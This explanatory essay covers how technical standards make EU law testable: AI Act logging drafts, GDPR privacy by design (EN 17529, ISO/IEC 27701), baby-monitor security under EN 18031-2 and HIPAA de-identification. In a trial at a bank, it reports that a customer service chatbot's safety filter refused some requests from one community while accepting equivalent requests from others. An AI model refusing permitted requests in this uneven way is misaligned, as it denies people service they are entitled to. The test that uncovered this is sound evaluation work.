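- It applies across sectors as far as possible, with additional requirements for particular sectors or types of system where necessary.
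- It suits current techniques, including products built on general-purpose AI models.
- It fits with the other standards and makes dependencies and trade-offs between requirements explicit.

The JRC also warns against too many requirements, especially abstract ones. A hundred clauses that each call for "suitable" measures would create a lot of paperwork but do little to clarify what is required.

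The illustrative clause has explicit criteria but is poorly suited to use across sectors, since a field for the recruiter makes no sense in a system that monitors a power grid. Explicit criteria and use across sectors conflict to some extent, because a clause for every sector has to leave out details that would make it easy to test in one of them.

For logging, the JRC proposes a compromise in which a general standard would set a minimum list of information, such as timestamps, versions, user actions and decisions, plus some items specific to machine learning. The standard would also set out how providers should draw up, implement, test and document a logging plan, including the criteria for choosing which events to log. The plan could take account of practical limits, such as the volume of data a system generates.

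### What the draft logging standards contain

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, while the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act and contains the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had just reached public enquiry, so both could still change.

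The opening requirement in CEN's draft stays very close to Article 12 and tells engineers little that was not already in the law. It requires the system to have "the technical capability to automatically record events throughout its life cycle", for purposes that largely repeat those in the Act.

The next clause requires the provider to determine a level of traceability for the system that is "appropriate to its intended purpose", again the Act's own phrase. But it adds a table of questions about the hazardous situations the provider has identified. One question is whether the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider has to keep the logs until it is possible to identify the harm and attribute it.

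Here the drafters narrowed an open-ended legal test without fixing a number. Two providers with the same product now have to answer the same question, and an assessor can check that a "yes" led to longer retention. The providers may still answer differently, since one might count a lost job opportunity as irreversible and the other might not. An applicant may also discover discrimination only years later, if at all.

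The draft also has separate clauses on events that indicate a substantial modification, events for monitoring after sale and events that help the deployer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists a summary table of events to log in its contents. Article 12 already sets minimum content for remote biometric identification logs, and the draft's clauses on these follow the Act closely. The items they cover include periods of use, input data and the people who review matches.

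The international draft from ISO/IEC gives more of the engineering detail. It lists a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a level of severity as optional parts of a log entry ("can"). It only recommends timestamps on entries about events ("should"), although the JRC included them in its minimum. If a provider uses timestamps, their accuracy must be "appropriate" to the type of event and its role. The illustrative clause replaces "appropriate" with one second, which is possible only because it covers a single product.

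A later clause in the international draft sets out what information logs must contain. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that also sells consulting on the subject, reports that logs must capture error codes, messages, severity and context, along with failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The logs also need timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields suit an engineer looking for a fault, but they would not necessarily explain to a rejected applicant why software that was working as designed gave her a low score.

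The international draft leaves many of the other choices to the provider, who must explain them. Where applicable, the technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing events, the precision of timestamps, and any limits due to privacy or storage. It must also specify what happens when the log's memory is full. The draft accepts any specified response, whereas the illustrative clause prescribes what the hiring system does when it cannot write a record. An assessor can easily check that an explanation exists, but must know the product well to judge whether it is convincing.

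Both drafts address events that nobody anticipated. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The CEN draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, and that reassessment could eventually reveal the missing scanned CVs.

Choosing which events to log is harder for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. A recruitment agent may search a database, rank candidates, book interviews and send rejections. A log of only the final ranking would miss a rejection email sent to the wrong person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is also a sensible first draft of the list of events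 to log.

### Mapping the whole Act to checks

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for all the EU AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* groups these requirements under 11 headings, divides them into 48 smaller ones and assigns 66 verification methods. It distinguishes tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which check procedures, documents and safeguards. It also marks whether each method applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

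Only 13 of the 66 methods are tests. All four methods for record-keeping are controls, which check for an operational logging system, version control, records of where models and datasets came from, and policies on retention and deletion. An assessor could tick the first after seeing that a log exists. The scripted test of the hiring software would show whether the log is complete, so at least part of the duty can be tested more directly than the mapping suggests.

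The researchers applied their mapping to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. For record-keeping, the provider would log detections, the rules that triggered them, the explanations shown to engineers and any switch to a fallback mode. Some entries in the case study describe completed work, while others are instructions for the future, such as ensuring that a fallback exists. The case shows that people can use the mapping to organise an assessment, but not that two assessors using it would reach the same verdict.

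The mapping also mistakenly cites Article 18 for the duty to retain automatically generated logs. Article 18 covers documentation, and the duty is in Article 19. A company that copied the citation into its own table could check the wrong article when the law changed.

A test mapped to a legal requirement still needs a threshold for compliance. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, point out that there is often no agreed threshold for bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability. They propose a cycle in which organisations map a legal requirement to a test, run the test, report the result, learn from it and adapt. *MARLA* deliberately does not prescribe how to translate a legal concept into a metric, which they acknowledge is the real difficulty. They advise recording how assessors chose the metric, so that later standards can draw on their experience.

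Their trial with a Luxembourg bank shows why the written test should remain open to revision. The team began with seven sensitive categories, such as country of origin, for checking a customer service chatbot for bias. A workshop with the bank's customer service staff helped expand the list to eleven. The staff then outlined more than a hundred test cases in three languages.

The tests found no openly discriminatory answers, but they did find that the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests from members of one community while accepting equivalent requests from others. Nobody had designed the tests to find that problem, and a pass condition that checked only for offensive answers would have missed it.

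A second trial tested an AI agent that works through a legal checklist. Covenance, an Italian start-up, uses the agent to collect information for the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky data processing. The team compared two language models in English, Italian and French and found significant differences between languages. No GDPR experts took part, so the team had to assume the correct answers. The comparison can help the company choose a model, but it cannot establish how often either model gets the law right. Measuring that would require lawyers to write the reference answers before the test begins.

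## Privacy as a design procedure

Article 25 of the GDPR requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to build data protection into its processing. Unlike the AI Act's logging rule, which specifies something a system must produce, Article 25 specifies no feature, so the controller must work out what the duty involves. Standards bodies have mostly responded by setting out steps to follow during design, and have seldom specified a result that the finished product must reach.

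### The duties in Article 25

Article 25 of the GDPR (*Data protection by design and by default*) requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the data protection principles into practice "in an effective manner". One of these principles is data minimisation, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The article's example of a measure is pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes. The duty applies both when the controller chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself, so waiting until after a product's launch to add privacy features is too late.

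Unless the user decides otherwise, the article's second paragraph allows the controller to process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A default setting may not open personal data to an indefinite number of people, so a social network should not show a new member's profile to the whole internet until the member chooses to.

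To decide which measures are appropriate, the controller weighs several factors. For an app that records people's runs, they might raise these questions:

| Factor | Question for the app's maker |
|---|---|
| State of the art | Can an ordinary phone calculate the distance without sending the route to a server? |
| Cost of implementation | What would it cost to build and maintain that version? |
| Nature, scope, context and purposes | How precise are the routes, how many people use the app, and are some of them children? |
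| Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Could a stalker work out where a runner lives? |

Article 25 does not specify how much cost a given level of risk justifies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) after a public consultation. Under the guidelines, a company may choose a cheaper measure if it is equally effective, but it cannot excuse a breach by claiming it could not afford to comply. The consultation draft also required controllers to keep up with technical progress and be able to show that their measures work, according to the summary *EDPB, Guidelines 4/2019 on Art. 25 GDPR, 13 November 2019*. The article's paragraph on defaults does not repeat the list of factors that includes cost, so cost is an even weaker excuse for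 collecting unnecessary data by default.

Some lawyers think the article is too vague to enforce. Dewitte, in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design*, quotes Ari Waldman's view that the vague wording leaves the provision "meaningless". This criticism is too strong for the rule on defaults, which a regulator can apply to a public profile fairly easily. It fits the first paragraph better, because two competent engineers could weigh the same factors and build different products.

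### Why standards prescribe steps

A standard that required a specific result would have to suit very different products. A 30-day limit on storing location data would be too long for an app that needs a location only to show the local weather, and too short for a running app whose users want to compare this spring's runs with last spring's. The maker of a component may not know how it will be used, since the same camera module can end up in a doorbell or a hospital ward.

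Steps also fit the way many companies already work. Under quality management standards such as ISO 9001, companies plan, check and improve their work, and a privacy standard can add tasks to that cycle. The privacy scholars De Hert and Papakonstantinou, quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2015), considered technical standards relevant to privacy but observed that these standards focus on the effectiveness of processes rather than on an adequate level of protection.

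### The Commission's request M/530

The European Commission asked for a procedure from the start. Its standardisation request M/530, adopted in January 2015, covered security technologies such as surveillance cameras. According to *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection* (Kamara, 2017), the Commission wanted one or more European standards for managing privacy while designing, developing and producing these technologies. It also wanted companion documents explaining how to do this, with roles, tasks, hardware and software requirements, and templates.

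The request was meant to close a gap in the law. An airport that installs cameras is the controller and must comply with data protection law, but it cannot redesign the cameras. The manufacturer can, but has no duties under that law unless it processes personal data itself. A voluntary standard would let manufacturers show customers that they had taken privacy into account.

OpenForum Europe disputed the request while it was still a draft. Its *OFE Comment on the Draft standardisation request* complained that the Commission had not consulted its own advisory platform on technology standards. The draft also ignored the privacy work of W3C and of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

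Kamara also objected that the Commission issued the request while legislators were still negotiating the GDPR, so the request rested mainly on the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) explains that the Directive had no exact equivalent of Article 25, only similar provisions with a strong focus on security. The request also used the term "privacy by design", whereas the GDPR uses "data protection by design". Most importantly, Kamara thought the concept was not yet settled enough to standardise.

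The timing problem largely disappeared because the drafters worked from the final GDPR. (Their 2020 draft still referred in one place to Article 23, probably a leftover from the Commission's 2012 proposal, where the duty had that number.) Kamara's doubt about the concept, however, remained justified. Almost four years after the request, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found in *Guidance and gaps analysis for European standardisation* (2018) that standards work had still not made clear what privacy by design meant or how to implement it.

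The standards bodies also split after CEN and CENELEC formed a joint working group in 2015. ETSI took part at first but then prepared its own documents on subjects such as identity management and encryption. The CEN and CENELEC committee that took over the work did not meet until July 2017, according to its chair's slides, *New CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees for Infosec and Data Protection Standardization* (Guarino, 2017). That left 18 months before the January 2019 deadline, but a European standard usually takes about 27 months to develop, according to the same slides. CEN approved EN 17529 in December 2021 and published it in May 2022, more than three years late.

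By then its scope had grown from security technologies to all business sectors. According to iTeh Standards' *M/530*, two technical reports cover the original subject, with recommendations on video surveillance and biometric access control.

### How EN 17529 works

SIST, Slovenia's standards body, published the standard's public preview, *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022). According to the preview, the standard avoids uniform product requirements because products differ too much in their parts and architecture, which is also the reason the camera module suggests. Under the standard, the manufacturer therefore divides its product into types of module, called "perspectives". There are ten perspectives for products, including components, storage, the user interface and the application, and a separate list for services.

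A table then shows which requirements apply to each type of module. The requirements are grouped under 16 headings, including data minimisation, erasure, consent, storage limitation and transparency. The drafters derived them by going through the GDPR's duties for controllers and asking which functions a customer would need in a product to fulfil those duties. For instance, a customer cannot honour an erasure request if the software cannot delete records.

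Another clause covers the development process. Its wording is public only in the June 2020 draft, SIST's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2020), and the final text may differ. In the draft, the person responsible for design "shall logically disassemble the intended market offer" into layers, its term for modules. An auditor can check this by asking for the resulting list. The person responsible for development must define "the utmost privacy-aware default settings possible for any configurable function". This is closer to requiring a result, but "possible" leaves room for argument, because switching location off makes a navigation function as private as it can be but also useless.

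The draft lets manufacturers declare their own products "privacy-aware" and assign them a level:

| Level | Condition in the 2020 draft |
|---|---|
| A | All requirements met without trade-offs, plus an impact assessment and extra design measures for sensitive data |
| B | All requirements met without trade-offs |
| C | More than 95% but less than 100% met |
| D | More than 80% but less than 95% met |
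| E | More than 50% but less than 80% met |
| Z | Less than 50% met |

A percentage treats every requirement as equally important. If 40 requirements apply and a product fails only one, it scores 97.5% and reaches level C, even if that one is the requirement to minimise data. The bands also have gaps, so a product that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores exactly 95% and belongs to no level. The final standard keeps self-declaration and levels of achievement, though the preview does not include its thresholds.

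Some of the wording in EN 17529 became weaker before publication. The draft listed "foundational" principles, including that default settings "shall" be secure and privacy-aware. In the final text they "should" be, which makes the principle a recommendation. The final text also describes the development process as an "exemplar". The draft was also meant to guide the people whose data the product would process, but the final text is written for suppliers who sell to system integrators, so a shopper is unlikely ever to see a declaration under the standard.

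### Legal effect and revision

EN 17529 has an annex that links it to Article 25 of the GDPR, like the annexes in the AI Act standards, but the standard does not give a presumption of conformity. The Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *SRPS EN 17529:2022* (2022), lists the GDPR as related law without the mark for a harmonised standard, which means the Official Journal has no reference to it. The Estonian entry, EVS's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), lists no EU law at all. Citation in the Official Journal might not have helped much, because the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, has no provision that gives a presumption of conformity to those who follow a cited standard.

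The GDPR places the duty of data protection by design on controllers. A recital only encourages manufacturers to consider data protection, although separate product laws set privacy requirements for some connected devices. The introduction to EN 17529 says the duty falls on controllers "and implicitly manufacturers", but a later clause correctly states that manufacturers have no obligation under the GDPR. In practice, the standard matters when a customer asks for it. A hospital buying patient software can use the contract to require a declaration that the product conforms to the standard, and keep that declaration as evidence that it chose its supplier with care, but it must still configure and use the software lawfully.

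CEN and CENELEC began revising the standard on 27 April 2026. According to *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, the project page of Germany's standards body, DIN, the revision will align the text with newer ISO and IEC standards, add high-level requirements and ensure that it accurately reflects all relevant GDPR requirements. The last aim suggests the committee sees gaps in the 2022 edition. The committee also wants the new edition to support a GDPR certification scheme, which would need firmer criteria than a manufacturer's own percentage.

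### Consumer products and management systems

ISO 31700-1, published in 2023, focuses on consumers' needs. ISO's consumer policy committee proposed the standard, which covers a product's whole life, including what happens to the data when someone sells or discards the product. A company must find out what privacy consumers want, design an interface that lets them exercise their rights, assess the risks, and then design, test and operate privacy controls. It must also prepare for data breaches and answer complaints. The standard does not require particular technologies or guarantee consumers a particular level of privacy. Its companion, ISO/IEC's *Consumer protection*, works through use cases step by step, but as a technical report it adds no requirements.

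ISO/IEC 27701 sets requirements for an organisation-wide privacy information management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which an organisation manages personal data. The first edition, from 2019, extended the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and a company could not certify its privacy system without ISO/IEC 27001 certification. The second edition, published in October 2025, removes that requirement, which allows a small company to certify its privacy system alone, although the standard still contains security controls.

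Under ISO/IEC 27701, an organisation defines which activities its privacy management system covers, assesses privacy risks and selects controls from an annex. It must justify any control it leaves out. The annex has separate lists for controllers and for processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. One control for controllers limits collection to what is relevant, proportionate and necessary for the stated purposes. The organisation then audits itself, has management review the results and corrects any problems.

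| | EN 17529 | ISO 31700-1 | ISO/IEC 27701:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A product or service and its modules | A consumer product over its whole life | An organisation's handling of personal data |
| Main task | Match modules to requirements and declare a level | Learn what consumers need and build controls around it | Run a cycle of risk assessment, controls and review |
| What an auditor can check | The list of modules, the functions and the basis for the declaration | Consumer research, risk assessments, test results and plans for end of use | Scope, choice of controls, records, internal audits and corrections |
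| What can still go wrong | The customer switches the functions off | The controls work but the product collects too much | A certified company releases an intrusive product |

An ISO/IEC 27701 certificate is the easiest of these results for an outsider to recognise, but it gives the least information about any one product. The auditor examines a sample of the company's activities, which may not include the app a particular customer is worried about.

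### A decision about location sharing

Suppose the maker of the running app wants new users to share their routes with everyone by default, because runners will then find each other sooner. Under the 2020 draft of EN 17529, the decision would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company determines whether it has an active role in processing personal data. It stores the routes on its own servers, so it does.
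2. The designer divides the product into modules. The app, its user interface and the cloud storage are all relevant to location sharing.
3. The designer looks up the requirements for those modules, including data minimisation, confidentiality, storage limitation and transparency.
4. The designer checks for sensitive data. The app also records heart rates, which are health data, so the company has to carry out an impact assessment. The assessment finds that routes usually begin and end at the runner's home.
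5. The designer considers particular groups of users. Schools use the app, so the company adds stricter settings for children.
6. The developer sets the most privacy-aware default possible, which is to share routes with nobody.

Article 25 leads to the same answer more directly, because a default of sharing with everyone would open the data to an indefinite number of people without any action by the runner. The procedure is more useful for questions the article does not settle. For example, the impact assessment might lead the company to hide the first and last 200 metres of a route even when a runner chooses to share it.

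ISO 31700-1 would add research with runners. The company might learn that many take "share with friends" to mean sharing with people they know, while the app includes anyone who follows them. It would then have to fix the wording and test the new screen. Under ISO/IEC 27701, the company would record why it collects location data, how long it keeps the data and who approved the setting. An auditor could trace that decision from the risk assessment to the released version and ask what happened after the last complaint.

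A different product could justify sharing location by default. People buy a personal alarm for an elderly relative to send a precise location to a carer after a fall. If the wearer had to switch sharing on in a menu first, the alarm might not send the location when it was needed. The maker could still restrict sharing to emergencies and to named carers.

### Procedure and data minimisation

Switching off sharing in the running app hides the routes from other runners, but the company still receives them all. The company could complete all six steps and pass an audit without collecting less data than before.

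In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), published before the GDPR existed, Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued that the usual principles of privacy by design were too vague to guide engineers, and that engineers had to start with data minimisation. Otherwise, a company can offer clear notices, good security and plenty of settings while keeping a database it never needed.

One example is a road toll that depends on where and when people drive. In the obvious design, a box in the car reports its position to a central server, which calculates the bill. In the alternative, the box calculates the bill itself and sends only the total, along with cryptographic commitments to the trips behind it, which work like sealed envelopes. If a roadside camera photographs the car, the operator can ask the driver to open the envelope for that place and time. This lets the operator catch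 a box that under-reports without seeing the other trips. Both designs could come with an impact assessment and a privacy policy, but only the first creates a record of every driver's movements.

Defenders of procedures can reply that the right result depends on context, and the paper's own examples support them. The toll system hides drivers' trips but reveals their identities so the operator can bill them. The paper's other example is an online petition that shows what people support without revealing who they are. A rule that every system must hide identity would suit the petition but make the toll impossible to collect.

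This is a good argument against a uniform list of forbidden data, but it does not justify a procedure that does not include checking whether a design with less data would work. EN 17529 and ISO/IEC 27701 do include data minimisation, but what counts as necessary depends on the purpose, which the company writes. If the purpose is to tell runners how far they ran, the company needs one number per run, but if it is "personalised training insights", the company could seem to need every route they have ever taken. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific and legitimate, so a regulator can reject a convenient description, but an auditor checking a management system is less likely to.

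A process requirement could address this more directly, for example by requiring the company to describe the design that would send the least personal data to its servers and, if it chose another, to record why. An auditor with some engineering knowledge could compare the two designs and would notice if the company had never considered calculating distances on the phone. If the company had considered it and rejected it as too expensive, someone would still have to decide whether the saving justified keeping a map of each runner's habits.

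## Privacy as checks on a product

Article 3(3)(e) of the EU's Radio Equipment Directive requires certain connected devices to include safeguards for their users' personal data and privacy. The Directive covers products that communicate by radio, including anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The Commission applied the article to internet-connected devices, childcare equipment, toys and wearables that process personal data, and manufacturers have had to comply since August 2025. Unlike Article 25 of the GDPR, it binds manufacturers even if they never handle personal data themselves.

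EN 18031-2, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), is the harmonised standard for this requirement. Most of its roughly 200 pages describe checks on a finished device. It leaves the manufacturer's design process to other documents, so it takes nearly the opposite approach to EN 17529, the standard on data protection by design.

### How EN 18031-2 works

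The manufacturer first lists what the device has to protect. A "privacy asset" can be personal information, a function that processes it or a setting that controls the function. A baby monitor's privacy assets include the live picture, the recording function and the setting that switches on the microphone. The manufacturer also lists "security assets", such as passwords and encryption keys.

It then works through eleven groups of requirements. Most groups start with whether the device needs a particular mechanism and go on to whether the mechanism is good enough. Five of them show the pattern:

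| Mechanism | When the device needs it | Accepted reasons for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | People or other devices can reach a privacy or security asset | Public access is the intended function; the surroundings already keep unauthorised people out; the law does not allow it |
| Authentication over a network | Someone could read or change protected information, or use a privacy function | The intended function requires open access; only authorised users can reach the network |
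| Updates | Software affects a privacy or security asset | Functional safety rules out updates; the software cannot change; other measures protect the assets for the device's whole life |
| Logging | Internal activities matter to privacy assets or their protection | A legal obligation prohibits logging |
| Deletion | The device stores a user's personal data or sensitive security settings | None |

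Decision trees guide these choices. Each path through a tree ends in "PASS", "FAIL" or "NOT APPLICABLE", and the manufacturer has to justify the path it took.

An assessor can then make up to three checks: reviewing the path and its justification on paper, searching the device for anything the manufacturer left off its lists (for example, with a network scanner), and testing the mechanism itself. To test logging, the assessor triggers an event and looks for it in the log. To test a password change, the assessor confirms that the new password works everywhere and the old one no longer works anywhere.

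### A baby monitor in the decision tree

Suppose a monitor sends video to the parents' phones through the manufacturer's server. The tree for access control takes each asset separately. For the live picture, the questions and answers are roughly these:

1. Is public access to the picture part of the intended function? No. According to the standard's guidance, full public access to privacy assets is generally not a reasonable function, especially in childcare.
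2. Do the surroundings keep unauthorised people out? The manufacturer could argue that the monitor sits inside a locked home. But the guidance points out that people outside a home can often reach its wireless network, and this picture also travels over the internet. The answer is no.
3. Does the law rule out access control? No.
4. Does the monitor control access to the picture? Yes, the app shows it only to accounts that a parent has approved. The path ends in "PASS".

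A "yes" to any of the first three questions would have ended the path in "NOT APPLICABLE".

Suppose the monitor also stores short sound clips, which any device on the home network can download. If the manufacturer listed the clips, their path ends in "FAIL" at the fourth question. If it left them off the list, the assessor's search should find them, and the monitor fails that check.

The rule for combining the results is objective but flawed. Under the clause on access control, the paper check produces an overall "FAIL" only if all the paths fail, or if a justification is wrong or missing. It produces a "PASS" only if no path fails, and every other combination counts as "NOT APPLICABLE". Read literally, this means a monitor with a protected picture and unprotected sound clips would neither pass nor fail. This is almost certainly a drafting error, because the neighbouring clauses give a "FAIL"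 if any path fails, and a sensible assessor would do the same here.

### Tests without thresholds

Many of the tests check the device against the manufacturer's description. The standard requires authentication to be "resilient against brute force attacks", in which an attacker tries one password after another. If the monitor relies on a delay between attempts, the tester measures the delay, but the standard sets no minimum length for it. The device must also keep "a minimum number of the latest events" in any log it stores internally, and the manufacturer chooses that number.

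The deletion test is weaker still. The tester confirms that the device has the deletion mechanism the manufacturer described, but the test does not include trying to recover deleted information. Only the guidance explains that deleting means making information permanently unrecoverable, so a careless tester could pass a device whose delete button just hides old recordings.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledge these limits in an annex to the standard. They explain that security testing has no equivalent of a thermometer, and that even two evaluators may differ slightly on what is appropriate. They say their approach improves the assessment but cannot solve this problem. A fixed delay or log size would indeed suit some products badly. Comparing a device with its description also has some value, because it catches manufacturers who describe protections they never built, but a parent cannot learn from it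 whether a device's protections are strong enough.

### Why the Commission restricted the citation

The European Commission cited the standard at the end of January 2025, about six months before the requirement took effect, but attached three restrictions. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) gives the reasons.

The simplest restriction is that the sections called "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption of conformity. The Commission explained that they contain justifications and examples, not specifications. This matters to manufacturers because some of the standard's most protective language is in the guidance, including the explanation of deletion and the advice to limit personal data in logs to what investigators of a security breach absolutely need.

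Another restriction concerns passwords. Under clause 6.2.5.1, a factory-set password must be strong and unique to each device, or the user must have to change it before or on first use. Clause 6.2.5.2 sets similar conditions for other passwords. But the committee added a note under each clause: "The user can choose to not use any password." The European Commission concluded that a device with this option would not properly address the risks of unauthorised access. The standard therefore gives no presumption of conformity if a device lets the user choose not to set and use a password.

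The third restriction concerns parental control. The tests for toys and childcare equipment allow several kinds of access control, and the Commission found that some might not be compatible with control by a parent or guardian. It did not give an example, but one could be "mandatory" access control, in which an administrator decides who gets access. If the manufacturer is the administrator, parents may be unable to stop someone else from using the camera.

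Clauses 6.1.3, 6.1.5 and 6.1.6 apply only to toys. Two of them require access controls that an "authorized entity" can configure, but the standard defines an entity as a user, device, equipment or service, so it does not have to be a parent or guardian. The guidance says it typically will be, but the guidance does not give a presumption of conformity.

Clause 6.1.4 is the only one that also covers childcare equipment such as baby monitors. It requires the equipment to restrict other people's access by default, but not to have settings that a parent can change. A monitor could therefore meet every clause that applies to it and still lose the presumption because it gives parents no control.

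### What a manufacturer has to do

A manufacturer that wants to keep the presumption must design its product to satisfy the restrictions. It removes the button that lets users skip setting a password during set-up. The password clauses apply only to devices that use passwords, so as worded they do not affect a monitor that recognises a parent's phone by a cryptographic key. The manufacturer also gives parents a way to control who can access the camera and microphone, and documents how this works.

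CAICT, a Chinese research institute for information and communications technology, gives similar advice in a summary of the decision. It suggests evaluating toys and childcare devices under clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6 in a way that guarantees parental access control. Three of those clauses do not apply to a baby monitor, but its manufacturer could use their tests as evidence.

If the manufacturer keeps the password-free option, it can still try to prove in another way that the device meets the law, but under Article 17 of the Directive it can no longer rely on its own assessment for this requirement. It must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, which either examines the design or approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. The assessor would probably want strong evidence, because the Commission has already said that such an option does not ensure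 conformity.

A tester can check the password restriction in a minute by trying to finish the set-up without a password. The restriction on parental control, which the Commission used to correct a weakness in the standard, is much harder to check because it is another open-ended legal test. The Commission did not specify whether parents must be able to see everyone who has access, block the manufacturer's staff or merely set a PIN.

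### How the text fell short

The password note passed a committee and the European approval process even though it conflicts with the standard's own rationale. The rationale for the same clauses calls it "imperative to enforce distinct passwords" and describes weak passwords as one of the most exploited ways into a device. EN 303 645, which the committee mapped clause by clause, had a password rule with no such exception.

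The committee may have had a practical reason for letting users skip the password. A password is a nuisance on a digital photo frame in a living room, and some users would rather take the risk. But skipping it can also harm someone else. If a parent skips the password on a baby monitor, a stranger may end up watching the child. The legal aim is to protect people's privacy, so a committee cannot rely on one user's preference alone.

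The restrictions appear in the Commission's decision, but the standard still contains the password note. An engineer who follows the standard exactly could therefore build a device that loses the presumption of conformity.

### The part of privacy that the checks cover

The checks mostly concern unauthorised access. Information security is only one of the eleven privacy principles ENISA used in its 2018 review. The others include consent, a legitimate and specified purpose, limits on collection, data minimisation and accuracy. EN 18031-2 partly addresses a few of these through its requirements on deletion and notifications, but it mainly covers security, as its title, "Common security requirements", suggests.

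Two baby monitors with equally good passwords, encryption and updates can handle sound differently. One analyses sound on the device and sends an alert when the baby cries. The other sends every sound from the nursery to the manufacturer, which keeps the recordings to develop new products. Both could pass the access control and authentication tests, because the manufacturer counts as an authorised recipient. The deletion requirement would not apply to the recordings on the manufacturer's servers, because it covers only data stored on the device.

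Clause 6.1.4 comes closest to limiting what the manufacturer receives. By default, it bars third parties from accessing a child's information unless the device's "intended functionality" requires it. But the manufacturer defines that functionality, much as the maker of the running app defines its purpose. It could, for example, advertise "sleep insights" based on a year of recordings.

A device can also start collecting more data after it is sold. When a change affects privacy, such as the collection of new categories of personal information, the standard requires a notification that describes the change and its effect. The clause does not require the device to give the parent a way to refuse.

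The annex that links the standard to the law also leaves out clause 6.10.7, which covers documenting what the device can sense. A manufacturer can therefore obtain the presumption of conformity without following that clause. The omission may reflect the Directive's focus on the device itself, but a buyer would reasonably consider an undisclosed microphone a privacy problem.

None of these gaps led to a restriction. In the title of its decision, the European Commission describes the requirements as ones "that relate to cybersecurity", so it shared the committee's narrow reading of a legal provision that mentions both personal data and privacy.

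This division of labour is defensible because a laboratory cannot judge from a device alone whether the manufacturer has a lawful purpose or treats people fairly, and because the GDPR already regulates whoever operates the cloud service. It is harder to defend for the amount of data, since a tester can record how much a monitor transmits during a quiet night and ask why it needs to send anything.

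Some standards work has tried to connect product functions to the wider principles. CEN's *Privacy management in products and services* (2025), a draft technical report on biometric access control, has headings for data minimisation, storage limitation, consent, objection to processing and automated decisions. Under "Fairness", it lists only age determination and an adjustable age threshold for children. These functions are easy to specify, but they leave out most of what people mean by fair treatment.

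### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Its main product requirements apply from December 2027. They go further on privacy than the checks in EN 18031-2. A product may process only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its intended purpose, and users must be able to remove their data easily and permanently.

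The first European standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of a product's life. It helps manufacturers organise their processes so that others can audit them, which fills a gap that EN 18031-2 deliberately left. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and those for specific product categories will contain the detailed requirements.

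The new standard also covers cloud services that support a product's functions. The European Commission gives the example of storing and retrieving recordings from a connected camera. For a baby monitor, the security assessment therefore covers the server as well as the device.

Publishing a standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. The Act classes baby monitoring systems as "important" products, so their manufacturers can assess themselves only if they fully apply cited harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. To use standards for this, manufacturers need the more detailed ones to be ready in time and accepted by the Commission.

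The Act's rule on data minimisation still depends on the product's intended purpose, so a manufacturer could again cite "sleep insights" as a purpose. A product standard could make that harder by requiring every baby monitor to work as a monitor with cloud analysis switched off. A tester could check this by blocking the connection to the manufacturer's server and playing a recording of a crying baby.

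## Privacy as a measurable property of data

When a hospital shares patient records with researchers, one of them might recognise a patient. Passwords and encryption do not remove this risk, because the researchers need to read the data. If nobody can work out whom the records describe, privacy law usually stops applying to them. For this reason, Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the purpose of altering a dataset to prevent identification legal rather than technical. The hospital's engineers still need a technical test for whether they have altered the data enough.

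### The two routes under HIPAA

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 US law, restricts how hospitals, doctors and health insurers use patients' data, but it does not cover data that no longer identify anyone. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* summarises the two ways to de-identify data. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient. Under the Expert Determination method, a qualified expert applies statistical or scientific principles and finds that the risk of identification is very small.

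The 18 identifiers include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital must also shorten dates to the year and postcodes to their first three digits, or remove the postcode altogether if 20,000 people or fewer live in the three-digit area.

Safe Harbor is the more predictable method. A programmer can automate most of it, and two hospitals with the same table should end up with nearly the same result. The exception is the last item on the list, which covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. A person has to notice, for example, that "mayor" in the occupation column could be such a characteristic.

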